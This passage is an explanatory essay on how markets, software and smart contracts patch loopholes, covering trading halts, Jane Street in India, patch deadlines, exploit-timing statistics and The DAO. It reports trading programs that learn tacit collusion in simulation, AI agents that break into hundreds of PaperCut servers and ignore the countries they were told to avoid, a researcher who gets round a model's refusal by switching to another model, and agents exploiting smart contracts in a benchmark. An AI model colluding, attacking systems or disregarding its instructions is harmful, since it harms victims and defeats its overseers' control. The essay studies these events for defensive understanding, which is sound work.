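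The stock market already had a general halt, but it required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and the Dow had not fallen that far. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of halts for individual stocks. If the price of an S&P 500 stock moved 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* (Gordon, 2010) reports that about 30 of those stocks had fallen that far on 6 May. The halts were in place within about five weeks of the crash, well before the final joint report on 1 October.

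In this first version, the halt began only after a trade had happened at the extreme price, so one mistaken order could stop trading in a healthy company's shares. The replacement, "limit up-limit down", blocks such trades in advance. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* dates its approval to 31 May 2012, and exchanges began to use it in April 2013.

The system sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, so if the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at one edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. In 2015 the bands were twice as wide near the opening and the close, when prices move more.

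On 24 August 2015, after a fall in Chinese shares, the bands set off a wave of trading halts. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that the most heavily traded fund, which tracks the S&P 500, had fallen more than 5 per cent before the market opened at 9:30 am. The E-mini had also reached its 5 per cent limit. Many shares opened late, which made it hard for traders to value the funds that held them.

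Trading was halted 1,278 times that day, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* gives an estimate that about 85 per cent of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade like a share. Some funds sold for far less than the value of their assets. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy found that the halts in funds came from a surge in trading combined with a shortage of firms willing to take the other side.

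The rule itself made things worse. If a fund had no opening trade, the system centred the price band on the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. Suppose a fund closed at $100 on Friday and is worth $95 on Monday, but the only offers are to buy at $60 and to sell at $100. The midpoint is $80, so a 10 per cent band runs from $72 to $88. Nobody can trade the fund at its real value of $95, so trading soon stops.

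The exchanges found that most of the halts were in securities without an opening trade. Under Amendment 10, which the SEC dates to 18 July 2016, the system generally uses the previous close instead. In the example, the band would run from $90 to $110, which includes the fund's real value. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reports that the exchanges also worked on common procedures for restarting trading, because their different procedures had added to the confusion.

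The exchanges therefore continued patching, but now they were patching the safeguard itself. The amendment took almost eleven months, during which the halts, though faulty, still limited extreme trades. That seems much better than having no protection while regulators looked for the cause. But halts may prevent people who urgently need to sell from doing so, and they don't stop slow exploits. Sarao could profit from tiny price movements every day without coming near a 10 per cent threshold.

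### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs that learn from experience may create a different kind of slow exploit. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which such programs came to earn cartel-like profits, although they could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate.

Each program receives information about an asset's real value and decides how much to trade. Other simulated investors trade for unrelated reasons, which adds random noise to the price, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. A program that trades heavily on its information earns more at first, but it also moves the price towards the asset's real value, which leaves less profit for all the programs. If all the programs trade cautiously, they earn more in total, at the other investors' expense.

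The programs learn by reinforcement learning. They start by trying many different orders, keep an estimate of how well each one pays in each situation, and gradually settle on the best. Leaving aside a term for future profits, the update is

$$\text{new estimate} = (1-a) \times \text{old estimate} + a \times \text{latest profit},$$

where $a$ sets how much one result counts. The researchers compared the programs' profits with two benchmarks, what they would earn if they competed and what they would earn as a perfect cartel. If competition would yield 100, a cartel 140 and the programs earn 130, they have captured three-quarters of the possible gain from collusion.

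The programs reached profits above the competitive level in two ways. The first worked when there was little noise, because the price then revealed whether somebody had traded too heavily. The programs learned to respond to such a price by trading heavily themselves, which made cheating unprofitable. Economists have long known that this sort of threat can sustain human cartels.

When noise was high, the same result came from a flaw in learning. Suppose a program correctly estimates an average profit of 10 from a heavy trade and 8 from a cautious one. The heavy trade then happens to lose 30. With $a = 0.1$, the new estimate is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so the program switches to cautious trades. If it has stopped experimenting by then, it never corrects the mistake. When all the programs make this mistake, they earn more than they would by competing.

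American antitrust law has no obvious remedy for either case. The main provision against cartels, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and courts have long held that firms may lawfully take account of each other's behaviour without an agreement. Investigators normally look for messages or meetings, but neither case involves any. A ban on programs that retaliate would address only the first case. A ban on excessive profits would cover both, but enforcing it would require calculating what a trader would have earned in a competitive market, which is easy in a simulation and very hard on a real exchange.

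The simulation does not establish that this is happening in real markets. Its programs were simple, similar to one another and trained for a very long time under stable conditions, whereas real firms use different methods and can enter a market when they see easy profits. The closest field evidence comes from petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that in German towns where two stations competed, margins rose only after both had apparently adopted pricing software. That makes learned collusion plausible outside a simulation, but share trading has far more participants than a two-station town.

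### Jane Street and India's index options

On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) temporarily barred Jane Street, a large American trading firm, from the Indian market. It accused the firm of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. The main dispute is whether a set of trades was manipulation or ordinary business, which depends largely on why the firm made them.

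SEBI described a strategy that Jane Street allegedly used on days when index options expired. In the morning, the firm bought large quantities of bank shares and futures, which pushed the index up, while building a much larger position in options that would gain if the index fell. Later it sold the shares, and the index dropped. In the regulator's main example, 17 January 2024, the firm lost about 620 million rupees on shares and futures but made about 7.3 billion on options.

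The allegations cover 21 expiry days between January 2023 and May 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026). SEBI calculated that Jane Street made a net profit of 367 billion rupees in India between January 2023 and March 2025, but it treats only about 48 billion ($567 million) as unlawful gains. It also accused the firm of using a local company to get around a ban on foreign investors buying and selling the same shares within a day. That allegation is closest to a loophole in the strict sense, because an Indian company can legally make such trades.

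Jane Street denies manipulation and has described its trades as basic index arbitrage. If options imply a lower value for the index than the shares do, a trader can buy the cheaper of the two and sell the other, which normally brings the prices together. SEBI's best reply is that the two sides of a simple arbitrage should be roughly equal in size, but by its calculation the options position on 17 January was more than seven times as large as the purchases of shares and futures.

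The firm also has a reasonable complaint about the process. The National Stock Exchange in November 2024 and SEBI's own surveillance department that December reportedly found no evidence of manipulation and advised against further action. Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case* reports, however, that their reviews covered only 16 and 17 months of a 27-month period. The firm's lawyer told the appeal tribunal that a rival fund's complaint had prompted the new investigation.

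SEBI lifted the ban on 21 July 2025, after Jane Street deposited the disputed money. In September the firm asked the Securities Appellate Tribunal to make SEBI hand over more documents, including detailed trading records. SEBI replied that the identities of the firm's trading partners were irrelevant, and in October 2026 it accused the firm of delaying the investigation by demanding an "absurd" amount of data, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that the tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October. The tribunal does not appear to have ruled by early December, and its ruling will settle only the dispute over documents, leaving open whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

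SEBI changed the rules much faster. It had already begun to restrict index options in late 2024, mainly because small investors were losing so much money on them. Each exchange could keep weekly options on only one index, which ended the weekly Bank Nifty contracts. In May 2025 SEBI tightened the limits on the positions firms could hold at the end of the day. From October 2025 it also capped a firm's net position during the day at 50 billion rupees in options on any one index. By SEBI's figures, Jane Street's position on 17 January 2024 was equivalent to about 321 billion rupees, more than six times the new cap.

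Officials can enforce a cap on positions without deciding whether a trader is honest, an advantage it shares with the one-stay limit in drug-patent law. The cap also restricts genuine arbitrage, however. A firm could try to divide a large position among several companies (Jane Street had traded in India through four), so the exchange still has to find out who controls them.

Tighter rules may do little for the small investors SEBI wanted to protect. Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents* reports that SEBI's research found 91 per cent of individual traders in futures and options lost money in the year to March 2025, more than a trillion rupees in total. The gains SEBI calls unlawful, made over more than two years, equal less than 5 per cent of those losses.

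## Software: patch deadlines and attacks run by AI agents

An exchange can change its trading rules for everyone at once, but a software company can update a program for everyone at once only if it runs the program on its own servers. For other programs, each customer decides when to install the patch.

### From private report to installed patch

Researchers and software makers follow a routine, known as coordinated disclosure, that aims to get a patch to users before attackers learn of the flaw:

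1. Someone finds a vulnerability and reports it privately to the program's maintainers.
2. Both sides keep it secret while the maintainers write a patch. This period is the embargo.
3. The maintainers release the patch with a public warning, or advisory. The flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE).
4. Users install the patch.
5. The finder publishes the details.

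By convention, the finder of a flaw publishes it after 90 days or about 45 days after the patch, whichever comes first, according to the AI company Anthropic's account of its own practice. Without a deadline, maintainers could leave a flaw open indefinitely. The right length has long been in dispute. In *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011) studied three organisations that had recently set deadlines of 45 to 182 days, and found indirect evidence that 45 or 60 days might be too short to be practical.

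A patch gives attackers information, because anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one. Suppose the only change in a booking program is a line that rejects names longer than 200 characters. An attacker can guess that long names do something harmful in the old version, then look for servers still running that version. The IRS also described Son of BOSS publicly when it acted against it, but its notice warned every taxpayer at once, while a software patch protects only the machines it is installed on.

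Installation is usually the slowest step. An update can break other programs, so careful administrators test it first, and a hospital or factory may have few quiet hours when it can restart its machines. Installing updates quickly is also risky, because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into them. The software developer Simon Willison recommends waiting a few days before installing new releases of open-source components, so that others have time to notice any malicious code.

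The telecoms company Verizon measures the delay in its annual study of data breaches, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. It tracks flaws on a US government list of "known exploited" vulnerabilities, which attackers have already used. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

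The organisations may have been working as hard as before. The median organisation had 16 of these vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11, according to CISO Platform, a website for security managers. Multiplying by the share fixed gives 0.38 × 11 ≈ 4.2 in the earlier year and 0.26 × 16 ≈ 4.2 in the later one. This estimate is crude because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organisations fixed about as many flaws as before while the number to fix grew by almost half. The AI models of 2026 did not contribute to the increase, since Verizon's data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine (2026) points out.

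### A three-day deadline for the worst flaws

On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps the list of known exploited vulnerabilities, gave civilian federal agencies new patching deadlines. It expects attackers to use AI to shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

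- Can people reach the affected machine from the public internet?
- Is the vulnerability on the list of known exploited ones?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give partial or total control of the machine?

Agencies have three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, and in designated cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. They have two weeks or two months to patch others, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*, and the least urgent can wait for the next regular upgrade. The old rules allowed 15 days for machines exposed to the internet and about two weeks for known exploited vulnerabilities, according to the software company Automox. In practice, federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks.

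Press reports differ on what triggers the shortest deadline. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* gives the example of a flaw that meets all four criteria, while Federal News Network reports that three are enough. The difference matters most for new flaws, because a vulnerability gets onto the list only after somebody has exploited it. If the rule required all four criteria, the shortest deadline could not apply before then.

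CISA tested the scheme on the records of one large agency. Only 1 per cent of its vulnerabilities needed a patch within three days, and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA replies that it rejected a 24-hour limit because it wanted a deadline agencies could keep. The threat of punishment is unlikely to help much because, according to SecurityWeek, the 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline.

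Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the order, to start meeting the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its matching rules. It is therefore too early to say whether the three-day deadline is realistic.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut, a program that manages and charges for printing, is common in schools and universities. At the end of August 2026, an attacker used AI agents, models that can operate other software and carry out long tasks, to break into hundreds of PaperCut servers. The security company GreyNoise (2026) had been watching one of the attacker's machines since July and reconstructed the campaign.

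| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 27 August | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
| Monday 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker opens an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and the program, with and without the patch |
| 15:54 | The attacker compares the two versions and develops exploits |
| 16:09 | A search finds 462 possible targets |
| 18:39 | The attacker breaks into the first real server, in Australia |
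| 21:00 | The attacker has full control of that organisation's network |
| Tuesday 1 September, 08:30 | The agents begin the main campaign and break into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and 78 in the first hour |
| 23:12 | The attacker has broken into more than 223 servers |
| Wednesday 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first victim in just under four hours. The campaign reached at least 440 servers in 48 countries, nearly half of them belonging to educational institutions. Hundreds of agents carried out the attacks, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. A person was still in charge, and at one point the software paused for permission to continue.

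GreyNoise could identify 395 organisations and found that the attacker had gained full control of the network at only 12 of them. That number is weak evidence of how well the others were defended, because the attacker had not yet followed up on many of the break-ins when GreyNoise last looked. Where the attacker gained full control, it took 5 to 144 minutes. The agents also collected login details from 280 servers, so the damage extended well beyond those 12 networks.

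Ordinary precautions helped. A web firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped at least one attack. In some cases the attacker gained full control through flaws that had been known since 2021 but that the victim had never patched.

The attacker also had trouble enforcing rules. The instructions told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa, but GreyNoise counted 20 of the servers in countries on that list. The company does not know why the agents ignored the list.

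PaperCut's customers had about four days to act, including a weekend. If the patch came with the advisory, an agency with three days to install it would have finished on Sunday, the day before the attack. But the flaw could not have been on CISA's list by then unless someone else had already exploited it. The three-day deadline would therefore have protected an agency only if meeting three of the four criteria were enough to trigger it.

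GreyNoise does not estimate how long a skilled team would have needed without AI, so it is uncertain how much of this speed came from AI. Criminals were comparing patched and unpatched programs long before language models existed. But the agents let one attacker develop the exploit, find targets and break into dozens of organisations within a day, which leaves less time for anyone who installs patches once a month.

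### When a rumour is enough

The PaperCut attacker started from a finished patch, but in some cases a hint about the flaw may be enough. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described one such case in August 2026. The OCaml team received a private report on 11 August and posted a proposed fix for public discussion on 14 August, according to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). Such discussions normally take a few days, and a release follows a week or two later. Within about ten minutes of the proposed fix being posted, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving requests that tested for this type of flaw.

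Madhavapeddy then asked his own AI agents to look for the vulnerability, and they found it from only a rough idea of what it was. Willison (2026), in *28th August 2026*, summarised the finding by saying that "just a rumour" was enough. When Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, Madhavapeddy switched to a DeepSeek model, so one company's safeguards offered little protection.

This is one person's experience with one flaw. Madhavapeddy knew that the vulnerability was real and could recognise the right answer, whereas an attacker who follows a false rumour may waste hours. Automated scanners also test public websites all the time, so some of the requests may have been a coincidence. Still, a hint makes the search easier, because an attacker who knows which part of a program to examine, and roughly what to look for, can ignore most of the code.

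Embargoes were designed to protect technical details, but maintainers have never been able to keep every hint secret, because they have to consult colleagues, warn major users and schedule a release. Willison (2026), in *642 posts tagged “security”*, quotes two of the organisations involved in a case where this went badly. The case concerned PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. On 24 August 2026 the security firm Wiz, which had used AI models in its search, told PHP's security team about vulnerabilities that let outsiders run their own code on a server. The team acknowledged the report four weeks later and planned to release a patch on 22 October.

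At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers appeared on forums and social media, without technical details. PHP brought the patch release forward by a day. About five hours after the leak, another security firm that had reported the flaws mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Exploits were circulating that night, before the patch came out at 14:00 the next day. The PHP Foundation thinks the video sped up the attackers' work, so the CVE numbers alone might not have led to exploits before the patch. Several firms knew about the flaws, and a mistake by any one of them could break the embargo.

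Willison thinks that existing embargo practices in open-source software are incompatible with discovery at this speed. But abandoning embargoes would be worse for many users, because attackers would get the details before any patch existed. According to a reader's summary under a post on Schneier's blog (Schneier, 2026), Madhavapeddy suggests in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and "virtual patching", in which a network provider blocks the attack before it reaches the vulnerable program. Private development would have hidden the OCaml fix for longer, but it would not have helped PaperCut's customers, because their attacker needed only the published patch.

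### Thousands of reports waiting for a fix

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its model Claude Mythos Preview to search for vulnerabilities in widely used software. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The number of reported vulnerabilities without a known patch had grown from 1,499 to 4,458.

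Maintainers fixed 532 vulnerabilities in those 164 days, or about 3.2 a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even without new reports. That estimate is probably too pessimistic because the pace has picked up. In September the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes, and that number tripled in less than two months. Anthropic may also miss unannounced patches.

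Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the early figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch and that Anthropic would not release enough detail for anyone to find out why. In June, one innocent explanation was that most of the 90-day periods had not ended. That no longer explains the missing patches for the 1,596 vulnerabilities reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to that group, only 39 per cent of it would have had a known fix by November, more than five months later.

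Many more potential vulnerabilities have not reached a maintainer. Anthropic's first scans produced 23,019 candidates, 6,202 of them rated high or critical. The company and six outside firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones, and more than 90 per cent were real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Someone has to confirm each candidate and explain it to the maintainers, and VulnCheck found that this had happened for only 9.8 per cent by September. VulnCheck warns that other people with similar tools will probably find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

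The people who receive the reports are often volunteers. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, wrote on Hacker News that the project had about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters contained something worth looking at. Handling the reports took a huge amount of his time, even though AI tools helped him sort them and draft fixes. He said the wait for a CVE number had grown from two or three days to three or four weeks.

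The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity ratings and other details to CVE entries, no longer tries to analyse them all. CIS's *Security Stagflation* (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Since April 2026 the database has prioritised known exploited flaws, software the federal government uses and other critical software. The remaining entries stay in the catalogue with no date set for analysis.

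So far the backlog seems to have done little harm. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck followed 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI, and reports that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities (*State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026). Only one of the 14 came from Glasswing. This is reassuring, but many of the flaws were new, and an unpatched flaw is fairly safe only while attackers do not know about it.

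### Is the time to exploit really under 20 hours?

Many warnings about AI and security cite the statistic that attackers now need less than 20 hours, on average, to exploit a vulnerability. The figure comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website by the security executive Sergej Epp, and spread through a briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) repeated it but referred readers to a critic who questioned its relevance.

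Zero Day Clock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* explains that the Clock measures the time from a vulnerability's appearance in the NVD to the first recorded attack. This is different from the time an attacker takes to write an exploit. The Clock leaves out vulnerabilities without a confirmed attack, which make up about 98.5 per cent of the total. For the rest, the average time fell from 830 days for vulnerabilities numbered in 2018 to 21 days for those numbered in 2025.

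The 2026 average has varied widely. It was 2.4 days in the guide's table, based on only 44 vulnerabilities, and minus 23 hours by August, according to Gerlach (2026), *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*. A negative average means the typical attack came before publication.

Recent years always look fast on this measure, because the slow attacks on their vulnerabilities have not happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit ten vulnerabilities from every year, five on the day of publication and five 700 days later. The average for an old year is 350 days. For the current year, only the first five attacks have happened, so the average is zero, even though attackers have not become any faster. Gerlach acknowledges this problem.

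The publication dates cause another distortion. The NVD publishes an entry 15 days late on average, according to Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps*. If a company announces a flaw on 1 March, attackers use it on 8 March and the database lists it on 16 March, the Clock records minus eight days, even though users had a week's notice.

In *Zero Day Clock*, the pseudonymous researcher Jericho (2026) makes the most detailed case against the statistic. He found that the site had defined its end point in one place as a confirmed attack and in another as the existence of an exploit, two events that can be months apart. He also argues that hardly anyone tracked attacks systematically in 2018, so the long delays of the early years partly reflect poor records. The site counted 320 vulnerabilities in 2024 that attackers had used on or before the day of publication, while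 the commercial database he works on had 89. He therefore has an interest in the comparison, but his criticism of the dates does not depend on it.

Other organisations measure different intervals and get very different results. Google's security firm Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, in a series compiled in *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026). The security company Rapid7 (2026) counts the days until CISA adds a flaw to its list. Garrity includes every vulnerability whose first known attack fell in the period, however old the flaw is.

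| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | NVD entry | First recorded attack | 830 days (mean, 2018) | 2.4 days (mean, early 2026) |
| Mandiant | Patch release | First attack | 63 days (2018–19) | −7 days (2025, estimate) |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Entry on CISA's list | 8.5 days (median) | 5.0 days (median) |
| Garrity | CVE publication | First known attack | 120 days (median, 2025) | 80 days (median, first half of 2026) |

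All four intervals have become shorter, so exploitation has probably sped up. The size of the change is much less certain, and "under 20 hours" is a poor guide to how long a typical organisation has to install a patch. Garrity's median avoids the problem of attacks that have not happened yet, but it includes some very old flaws, which are weak evidence of how fast attackers work today.

Mandiant's negative figure is the most worrying for patching, because customers cannot install a patch before it is released. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* similarly found that attackers had exploited half of 52 high-profile vulnerabilities before disclosure. The share is probably lower for ordinary flaws, because Qualys, which sells patching software, chose well-known cases.

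These statistics also cover only the first victim, and most organisations are not the first. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes security agencies from five English-speaking countries, which found that attackers have the most success within two years of a vulnerability's disclosure, and that the vulnerability becomes less useful to them as people patch it. An organisation that patches after the first attack elsewhere can still avoid being attacked later.

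Garrity's figures also show no sudden rise in early attacks. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, close to his counts of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, even though the number of published vulnerabilities had risen 45 per cent in six months. His data end in June, two months before the PaperCut campaign.

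## Smart contracts: code that is hard to patch and theft that is hard to reverse

Organisations that run ordinary software usually get a patch for a flaw, even if they install it late, but people who use a smart contract may never get one. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that no company controls and that thousands of computers keep identical copies of. It can hold money, take deposits and make payments without anyone's approval. On Ethereum, the best-known blockchain for smart contracts, nobody can normally edit a contract's code after it is published. Investors like this because the developers cannot change the terms later, but it also prevents the developers from correcting mistakes.

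Suppose a savings club publishes a contract that lets members withdraw what they put in, but a mistake in the code lets a member withdraw her money twice. A human treasurer would refuse the second request. The contract has no rules apart from its code, so it pays her again, and every computer on the network records the payment as valid. The mistake is therefore both a loophole in the rules and a vulnerability in the software.

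### The DAO and the fork

The first big test of this arrangement came in 2016 with The DAO ("decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund on Ethereum with no managers or employees. Members contributed ether, Ethereum's currency, and were to vote on which projects to finance. Within a month of its launch at the end of April, the fund held about 11.5 million ether, which was worth roughly $150 million and made up about 14 per cent of all the ether in existence.

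The flaw let a member withdraw the same money repeatedly, and programmers knew about it before the thief used it. One of them publicly described that type of bug on 9 June, and by 14 June proposed fixes were waiting for the members' approval. On 17 June someone used the flaw to take 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million.

An unrelated rule left time to recover the stolen ether. The exploit moved the ether into a new fund that had split off from the first, and the code barred withdrawals from a new fund for 28 days. The new fund's voting rules then delayed withdrawals a little longer. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same exploit to move most of the remaining ether out of the first fund before anyone else could steal it.

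Ethereum's developers first proposed a software update to freeze the stolen ether. Shortly before it was due to take effect, researchers noticed that attackers could use it to clog the network at almost no cost, so the developers dropped it. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that computers running the old software reject. The fork rewrote the ledger to move The DAO's ether to a contract that only paid refunds. A member who had bought 100 of the fund's tokens for 1 ether could exchange them for 1 ether.

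Holders of ether voted informally on the idea, with votes weighted by how much they owned. About 87 per cent of the weighted vote was in favour, but the voters held less than 6 per cent of all ether. Most of the network switched to the new version on 20 July.

A minority rejected the fork because they wanted a ledger that nobody could rewrite. They kept the old chain running under the name Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Anyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains. Ethereum Classic is still running in late 2026, but it has always been much smaller than Ethereum and therefore easier to attack. In 2020 attackers gathered enough computing power to rewrite parts of its recent history and spend the same coins twice.

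### Was the code the contract?

Opponents of the fork could point to The DAO's terms, which gave the code priority over any description of it. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker, whose identity was never confirmed, argued that he had simply used a feature of the contract and that the ether was legally his. Most opponents cared less about him than about precedent. If developers and large holders could undo one payment because it looked unjust, a government could press them to undo another, and people had bought ether partly because nobody was supposed to have that power.

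Supporters replied that the error was obvious. Hart's "indeterminacy of aim" hardly arises here, since no investor thought the fund existed so that one member could empty it. Supporters also pointed out that the fork was voluntary, since each operator chose which software to run, and that the ledger had only ever been permanent because people agreed to keep it that way.

The supporters of The DAO fork seem to have had the better argument. The fund's terms might bind its members, but they could not oblige everyone else on Ethereum to keep recognising the theft. Still, the opponents were right to worry about how the decision was made. Turnout was low, votes depended on wealth, and some of Ethereum's leading developers had ties to the fund. There was no court or written procedure to determine which mistakes deserved a fork, and there still isn't one.

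### Why later victims could not count on a fork

The DAO's thief had to wait before spending the stolen money, but most later thieves could spend theirs at once. Within minutes, a thief can exchange stolen coins with people who know nothing about the theft. To reverse the theft, a fork would then have to take the coins from those people or undo their trades and the trades that followed. Stock exchanges canceled trades after the 2010 flash crash, but nobody on Ethereum has the authority to do that.

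Later thefts also affected a smaller share of the community. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies, as Xiao, Killian and colleagues describe in a December 2025 study of AI and smart contracts. The loss was less than a thousandth of the value of all ether, so most holders had little reason to risk another split.

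In 2017 a user accidentally disabled a contract on which many digital wallets depended, permanently locking up about 514,000 ether. No one had stolen or received the ether, but in April 2018 holders still voted against a proposal to restore it, by about 55 per cent to 39.

Recovery now depends largely on who controls the stolen asset. In 2021 a thief took about $610 million from Poly Network, which moves assets between blockchains, and returned all of it over the next 15 days, apparently by choice. Companies that issue dollar tokens, digital coins that each stand for one dollar, can freeze them in any account. According to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), the issuers Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion within 40 minutes of the main theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. But the thieves kept about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer that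 could freeze them. The thieves emptied the exchange's wallets without exploiting a smart contract, but the same limits on recovery apply to money taken through one.

### Upgrades, pauses, audits and bounties

Many developers now make patches possible by splitting a contract in two. Users send requests to the first contract, which has a fixed address and passes them to a second contract that contains the working code. An administrator can publish a corrected version of the second contract and redirect the first one to it.

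This means that whoever controls the upgrade also controls the money. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025) gives the example of the exchange Bybit, which lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 after attackers upgraded the contract that held its funds. The wallet required several people's signatures, a common safeguard. Another safeguard is a compulsory delay. If an upgrade takes effect only after 48 hours, users can withdraw their funds before a malicious one begins. But a genuine patch must also wait 48 hours, during which anyone can study it to work out what it fixes.

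A pause switch gives the administrator less power. Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, quotes Mike Blank of the blockchain company R3, who thinks the important difference will be whether a stolen key can drain everything or only pause operations. A pause still locks in honest users, some of whom may urgently need to sell or repay a loan. It also can't stop a theft that takes a single transaction, though it can prevent further thefts. Balancer's developers had allowed themselves to pause each pool of money only early in its life. When the attack came, they could pause the newer pools, but the time limit had expired for many of the older ones.

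Audits help most before launch, when developers can still change the code freely. They cost money, delay the launch and miss flaws. Several firms had reviewed Balancer's code, which was then in use for years before the theft. Bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws, continue after launch, but sorting the reports takes work. Ng writes that HackenProof, a company that runs bounty programmes, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025, and that AI now sorts 70 per cent of them without human help. In October, the developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana blockchain, began requiring researchers to destroy one Solana coin for every report they want considered for a reward. This discourages spam, but a researcher who finds a real flaw also loses the coin if somebody else reported it first.

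### What AI agents can take in simulation

Smart contracts are convenient for measuring what AI can exploit, because the code is often public and the loss from a flaw can be expressed in money. Researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood on a given day, let an agent attack the copy, and count the simulated funds it takes.

In a joint project of Anthropic's fellows programme and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, Xiao and colleagues collected 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had 60 minutes to find a flaw in each contract and write a working exploit. Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the contracts, for a total of $550.1 million.

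Many of those attacks were public before the models' training ended, so the training data may have described them. Of the 34 contracts that attackers exploited later, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 and took $4.6 million. The amount the best models took had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. This rate is fragile, because two flaws account for 92 per cent of the $4.6 million. GPT-5 took $1.12 million by exploiting one of them, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it attacked every pool with the same weakness. The benchmark also excludes thefts that rely on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

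The same team then tested contracts with no known flaws. From the 9.4 million contracts published on Binance Smart Chain over six months, they selected 2,849 that issued a traded token, had public source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract, which left a profit of $218 before wages.

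The researchers' failure to reach the developers of either contract matters more than the profit, because coordinated disclosure assumes that a maintainer exists, reads messages and can change the code. The developers of the first contract did not answer the researchers' messages, and an anonymous volunteer eventually rescued the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second. Four days after the AI agents found that contract's flaw, a real attacker who had discovered it independently took about $1,000.

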